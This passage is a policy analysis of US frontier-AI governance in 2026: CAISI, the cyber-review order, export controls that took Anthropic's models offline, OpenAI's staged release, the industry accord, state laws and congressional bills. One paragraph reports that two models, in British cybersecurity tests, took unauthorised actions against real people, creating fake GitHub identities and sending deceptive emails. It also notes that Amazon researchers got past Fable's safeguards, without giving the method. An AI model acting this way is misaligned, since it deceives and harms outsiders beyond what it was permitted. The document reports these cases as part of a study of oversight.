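CAISI has also lost leaders and independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the office still had no permanent leader. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according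 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Outsiders can no longer judge the quality of CAISI's work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect. ABC News found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A customer or a foreign regulator may know that CAISI tested a model but not what it tested for or what it found.

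The order also gave CAISI no leading role. The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies consulted. The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks but is poorly suited to explaining its decisions in public. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

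### The arguments over a voluntary scheme

Sacks's prediction that voluntary review would become licensing is worth taking seriously, because something like it soon happened. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and critics began to speak of de facto licensing. A company that had seen this would find it harder to refuse a nonbinding request for early access.

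The export controls came from powers the government already had and could have used without Trump's order. The order also could not easily become compulsory. Just Security argues that a permitting scheme would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either. Sacks was right that cooperation might stop feeling voluntary, but cancelling the order would have left the government's export control powers in place.

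Frazier and Rozenshtein made a similar case in May, when the order seemed dead. They thought that without a formal process, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that officials settled case by case. They also thought large companies and infrastructure operators might hesitate to adopt new models whose risks nobody had checked, and that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House without an orderly procedure would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach.

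They offer no data for the first of these, and firms have many other reasons to adopt AI slowly. Their second argument is stronger, and the improvised response in June partly supports it. They are not neutral, since Frazier had earlier co-written a proposal for a similar review period, but they also describe the drawbacks of their own side's idea. A developer that takes part releases its models later than one that does not, and officials can favor some companies over others because the benchmark is classified and they have a say in who the trusted partners are.

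The signed order only partly solves the problem they describe, because the government now has a procedure but most of the people it affects can't read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, said the administration seemed destined to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The framework's key terms are reportedly undefined, so a developer near the frontier may be unable to tell on its own whether its next model is covered.

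Some secrecy is defensible, because a published cyber benchmark would show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Neither reason justifies hiding the timetable, the selection of partners or the handling of disputes. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Hardware export controls already work this way, using published figures such as processor speed.

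Smaller developers have conflicting complaints about the review. Some people close to the industry told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Others noted that companies outside the scheme face fewer obstacles while they catch up. It is too early to tell which effect is larger, and that may depend on whether the government ever lets companies advertise that they have been reviewed.

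Some of Trump's own supporters pressed for tougher rules. Days before the cancelled signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to him. Frazier and Rozenshtein say the letter asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, while Gizmodo says it urged Trump to sign the order and called for more government oversight. By either account, the signatories wanted more than the draft offered. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme misses any major developer that declines to join, a gap that compulsory tests would close. But if Just Security is right about the law, Trump could not have required such tests through an order like this one.

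The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive details of the most capable models in federal computer systems creates a target for spies and criminals, whether the scheme is voluntary or compulsory. The framework reportedly includes logs and secure storage, which are a sensible response, but outsiders cannot check whether they are adequate.

### What the review leaves untested

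The order covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon would fall outside its definition. The leaked version of the framework refers more broadly to national security risks, which might cover such a model. CAISI can also examine other dangers under its own agreements, so American testing may still cover risks that the order leaves out.

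Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is harder to cover in the review. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system when testers ask it to, not whether it would do so unasked. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Nolan reports that they created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and it traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Even so, nobody could have learned from a high score on a hacking test that the models might choose real targets.

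The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concludes from the leaks that the framework does not seem to address many of the core AI safety concerns. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift from safety, such as keeping models in line with human values, towards security against attack. Order 14409 has no equivalent of the Biden-era requirement that developers report self-replication results.

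The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed news of the exemption to three people familiar with the policy. According to Axios, the text adds that nothing in it should restrict such models after release. The best open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, which is a reason to examine the closed ones first. But testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal capability, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after launch, while nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

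Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has little power over their makers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, and that limits on their use in the United States are a separate negotiation. This explains why the framework omits Chinese laboratories better than it explains why it exempts American companies that publish their weights. Those companies are within the government's reach, and some told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

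## How Washington held back two companies' models in June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any licensing of AI models. By the end of the month, his administration had used a legal directive that threatened criminal and civil penalties to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI had also agreed to limit the launch of its next models after the administration asked it to.

### How an export control can switch off a model

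The Commerce Department can require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also run Biden's reporting survey, administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls also apply inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals.

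New controls usually go through public rulemaking, but the bureau can skip it by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

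A chipmaker that gets one of these letters can stop shipping to the buyers named in it. An AI company serves its models over the internet, so to exclude foreign nationals it would need to know every user's citizenship. If it cannot find that out, it has to cut off access for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not be enough, because the rule also covers foreigners living in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many businesses build models into their own software, so a client's foreign employee may use a model without ever logging in to the AI company's site.

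### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Accounts conflict on whether the government had agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the date several times and heard no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. But Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had asked Anthropic to delay and the company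 had declined.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon gave officials a report describing how its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the company's side, someone from the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. No legal order existed when that deadline passed. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model.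 Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable.

Allied countries also lost access. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could shut off.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

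In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks said publicly that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to one unnamed source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

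Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the weakness narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. It later reported that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist Anthropic had shared the report with, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

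The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question, although much of it comes from the company. The government has published no analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Yet according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held that view and still worried about this bypass, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without a published assessment.

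An export control was also an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard. If the bypass really gave users a weapon, American criminals could have used it as easily as foreign spies, but the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. It protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others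 thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

The White House's feud with Anthropic does not seem to have been the only reason officials held back the company's model. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and two weeks later officials also held back a model from OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the White House. The feud may still help explain why Anthropic got a directive and OpenAI got a request.

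### The terms on which the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

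Reuters saw Lutnick's final letter. As Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, relays it, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic published a fuller list of what it would do:

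- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff on hand to help
- tell officials promptly about significant ways around its safeguards, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary testing standard

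It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The first promise was partly old, because Anthropic had been giving the government early access for nearly two years. But previously the company could have stopped whenever it liked. The commitments in Lutnick's letter probably include this one, in which case Anthropic now risks another shutdown if it stops. Testing by agreement is now somewhat closer to a binding duty for Anthropic, though no legislature has voted for one.

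### An untested legal theory

Lutnick's directive rested on two legal grounds, and the law firm Mayer Brown describes both uses as novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the 2018 Act to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies.

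It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The bureau said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers the government's possible reply that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule exempts finished programs. The government's case is stronger for Anthropic's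 own foreign employees who handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. However, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that barring those employees could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the safeguard.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's page *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open conflict with the administration could have obstructed those plans. A developer in that position may settle even when it has a good chance of winning in court.

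### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next release with the government since before the Anthropic shutdown, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

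The preview began on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 partners got access and that the government approved each by name. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that it sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI assessed the model as below its "critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

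OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released the models two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch on 26 June, so the request delayed it by 13 days. OpenAI used some of that time for more testing by human experts.

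### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now has de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases as if they needed a licence although no law requires one. Conner concedes that no single step created this system. But once the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused. OpenAI accepted a restriction two weeks later and then waited for clearance. In Conner's view, the administration now decides what standards the leading models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

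Conner's main worry is favouritism. Because the rules are secret, a president could give early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's, or hold back one company's model while a competitor his family had invested in released its own. Conner offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

The best answer to Conner is that no developer needs a licence. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June without one, and the government then had to find a legal ground for stopping it. OpenAI described its preview as voluntary. All the models reached their intended users within weeks, and developers kept releasing frontier models through the autumn.

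This answer is right about the law, but officials have described something closer to a permit for the most capable models. One told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary route. These statements are better evidence for Conner's view than his reading of OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI was already cooperating before the directive.

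The autumn's releases show that the government was not blocking every model, but they cannot settle the argument, because a working licensing system would also let some models through. Conner's view would be weaker if a developer had declined review, released a model as capable as Mythos and suffered no consequences. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a case, because the government publishes neither a list of participants nor CAISI's results, and "is informed" letters are private.

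So "de facto licensing" is a fair description only for the few models near Mythos's level, and even for them the licensing depends on a threat that might not hold up in court.

### What a statutory power would add

Many of the critics do not object to the government having the power to stop a model. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European Union already has the statutory power to order a model withdrawn.

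| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Officials compared models with Mythos but published no test | A published threshold, with sensitive test details kept secret |
| Reasons | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence | Written findings, with a secure way to share classified evidence |
| Chance to fix the problem | Hours of calls, and a 90-minute deadline by the company's account | A fixed period, except in an emergency |
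| Appeal | An ordinary lawsuit, with no special procedure | Fast review by a court |
| Time limit | None | The order lapses unless officials renew it |

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about most of these points in a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Kessler later testified that the directive had gone through no interagency review and that none was necessary.

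Officials can reasonably reply that a dangerous model may need to be taken offline within hours. An emergency order with a short time limit would meet that concern. If the directive of 12 June had expired after 14 days, Lutnick would have had to justify keeping Fable offline on 26 June. Instead, he left it blocked that day without giving a date for its return.

A statute would restrain the government, but it could also let officials block a model for American users as well as foreign ones, without having to present a safety problem as an export issue.

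## What binds American developers: company pledges, state laws and bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, three months after Anthropic's models returned to the market, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it lets CAISI test its models.

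*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the Accord, a company sets technical controls on its models, an internal team monitors them, an outside auditor checks the company's work, and a committee of independent board members reviews its compliance.

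The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold the first meeting of the board committee

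The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the commitments is tied to a model's release. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and launch a new model on 2 January without breaking any commitment. The Accord does not require pre-release review, though it could in time lead to a form of it.

It also has no penalties. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and might displease an administration that had already used export controls against one of the signatories. Existing law could apply to a company that lied about its audit, because federal consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, but not to one that stopped taking part. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

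### What an audit of controls checks

A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a particular failure. Suppose a developer forbids launching a model until staff have finished its biological-weapons tests and a named executive has signed the results. An auditor would first ask whether the rule would work if followed. It might not if the executive who signs also earns a bonus for launching on time. The auditor would then compare the recorded dates of the tests, signature and launch for each model launched that year. If two of twelve models were launched before the executive signed, the control failed twice, even if both models were harmless.

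Someone testing the model would ignore those records and try to get it to help design a pathogen. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. A developer that follows its procedures perfectly may still release a dangerous model if its tests were too easy, and one with disorganized records may have a safe model.

Audits can find problems that model tests miss, such as whether employees can copy the weights unnoticed, or whether a company's published results match its internal records. They are also useful between launches, when companies use unreleased models internally. But an audit is only as good as the standard the auditor applies. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that outsiders write, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. Under the Accord's published deadlines, AI developers write their own minimum standards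 and choose their own auditors.

The timetable also limits what auditors can report at first. They may start work a month before the standards exist. An auditor can check a control's design the day a company adopts it, but needs months of records to judge whether staff follow it. An auditor who wanted six months of evidence starting on 31 January 2027 could not report on it before the end of July.

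### What three states require

Congress has not written binding rules for developers, but states have. California's SB 1047 came closer than any other state measure to requiring outside review before release. The bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's study of the bill's successor. SB 1047 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

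Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, a year later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. Colorado's law covers automated decisions rather than frontier models, but it became the main target of the federal campaign against state rules.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | The same thresholds | Businesses that make or use automated systems to help decide on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters |
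| Before or at release | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership filed with the state | Give business customers documentation, and tell people when such a system is in use |
| Afterwards | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Explain adverse decisions, and offer correction of wrong data and human review |
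| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $20,000 per violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Outside review before release | None | None | None |

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and protects its model weights. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

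The developer decides what the framework says, however, and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for at that level of cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Because SB 53 sets no fixed standard, the two sides argued about what OpenAI had meant rather than whether the model was safe enough.

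For each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators took part. It does not have to involve any. The state does not examine the model or approve the report, which the developer can publish on launch day. Large developers must also send California summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This is the closest American law comes to the reporting duty developers had under Biden, though the summaries go to a state emergency office rather than a federal agency with security expertise.

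New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law. New York's version requires faster incident reporting. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, while California has no comparable specialist regulator.

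Neither law covers every powerful model. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall below the compute threshold in both states. Under California's law, a start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to issue a basic report and disclose any serious incident, but it would not need a safety framework. The penalties are small. A single $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. For the largest developers, a public finding that they broke their own safety rules is probably a bigger deterrent than a fine.

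Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or age. Legislators postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower law in the table, which drops the general duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments. A bank that uses a chatbot model to screen loan applicants has duties under the new law, but the law does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

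### The federal effort to override state laws

Technology companies have argued since 2025 that Congress should replace state AI laws with one national rule. Their first big attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked two federal regulators to consider standards or policies that might override state rules.

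The order could not by itself override any state law. The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not a president's instructions to federal officials. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside a state rule of procedure. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law through regulation, but only with powers that Congress has given them, and Congress has given no agency general authority over AI models. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

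The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The second argument is weak because there is no federal statute on frontier models. The administration can also argue that a state is unlawfully regulating commerce in other states. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

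Its first test was in Colorado, where xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's original law. xAI argued that the law would violate free speech by forcing the company to change what its chatbot said. The Justice Department joined about two weeks later, arguing that the law denied people equal protection, partly because it exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity. Both arguments rest on the Constitution and would have been available without Trump's order. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law while the case was on hold, then replaced it before any court had decided the case.

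A working group set up by the governor had proposed a rewrite in March, before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit alone does not explain the new law. The case is also of little use in predicting the outcome of a challenge to SB 53, which contains no rules on discrimination. Such a challenge would more likely depend on whether a state can make a company publish its views on catastrophic risk.

Political pressure has sometimes worked better than litigation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, sponsored a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later won a state Senate seat by defeating an incumbent, so Republican voters there do not seem to have punished him for the bill.

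Only Congress could do what Trump wanted, and on 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. It proposed that Congress override state laws that put undue burdens on AI, and said states should not regulate AI development. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and fraud. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator.

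In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have given CAISI the statutory basis it still lacks. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the ban could override state laws on frontier developers. States could still have regulated how businesses use AI, so Colorado's law would probably have survived.

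One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who had defended Biden's reporting duty, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that it was harmful on balance.

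The main argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would be costly and confusing. Representative Scott Peters made it in July when he backed the successor to the June draft, in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The argument is reasonable for laws on hiring or lending, which differ widely between states, but weaker for the frontier laws. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds and ask for similar documents, so a developer that already complies in California mainly has to report incidents faster and file some extra paperwork to comply in New York. The June draft would have blocked these frontier laws and left the hiring and lending laws in place.

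By late November the trade group CCIA was still arguing for a single set of rules, but Congress was considering a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Could Congress let the government stop a release?

Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft in July with the FRONTIER Act. It covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and added duties for those that spent more on AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, says that developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The essay calls the act "a visibility bill at heart",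 though one with an emergency power. Its preemption was narrower than in June and covered only three functions.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of a stronger proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another, the MONITOR Act, the next day, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Both features contradict the White House's March framework.

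All three would also let the government stop a release, but they differ in what officials would have to find first.

| Bill | Who tests the model | How government could stop a release | What officials would have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding approval | Nothing against the model, since the developer needs a yes before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet federal safety standards |
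| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | By blocking the model | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal standards to measure it against |

The difference would matter most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers have had a model for a week and failed to make it design a working cyberattack, but think they might succeed with another month. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could refuse to approve the model for release until the testers had finished. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous. The tests so far would not show that, so the developer could probably launch. Under the SAFE AI Act, the result would depend on the standards. If they required a minimum amount of testing, the developer would have to wait until that was done.

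The MONITOR Act is therefore the only one of the three that would amount to pre-market approval. The others belong one step lower, at level 4 of the scale. Requiring approval better protects the public from models that nobody has examined properly, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold back safe models by doing nothing. If the regulator only has a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the regulator acts.

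Hashim and colleagues nonetheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, because it regulates more than the release of models. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which no current American rule requires. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as the deceptive emails two models sent during British tests last summer. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

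The draft's sponsors have tried to keep the emergency power narrow. Jacobs described it as a targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 February 2027, routine testing might not begin until August 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would not have the evaluators who are supposed to advise on when to do so, and would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary testing.

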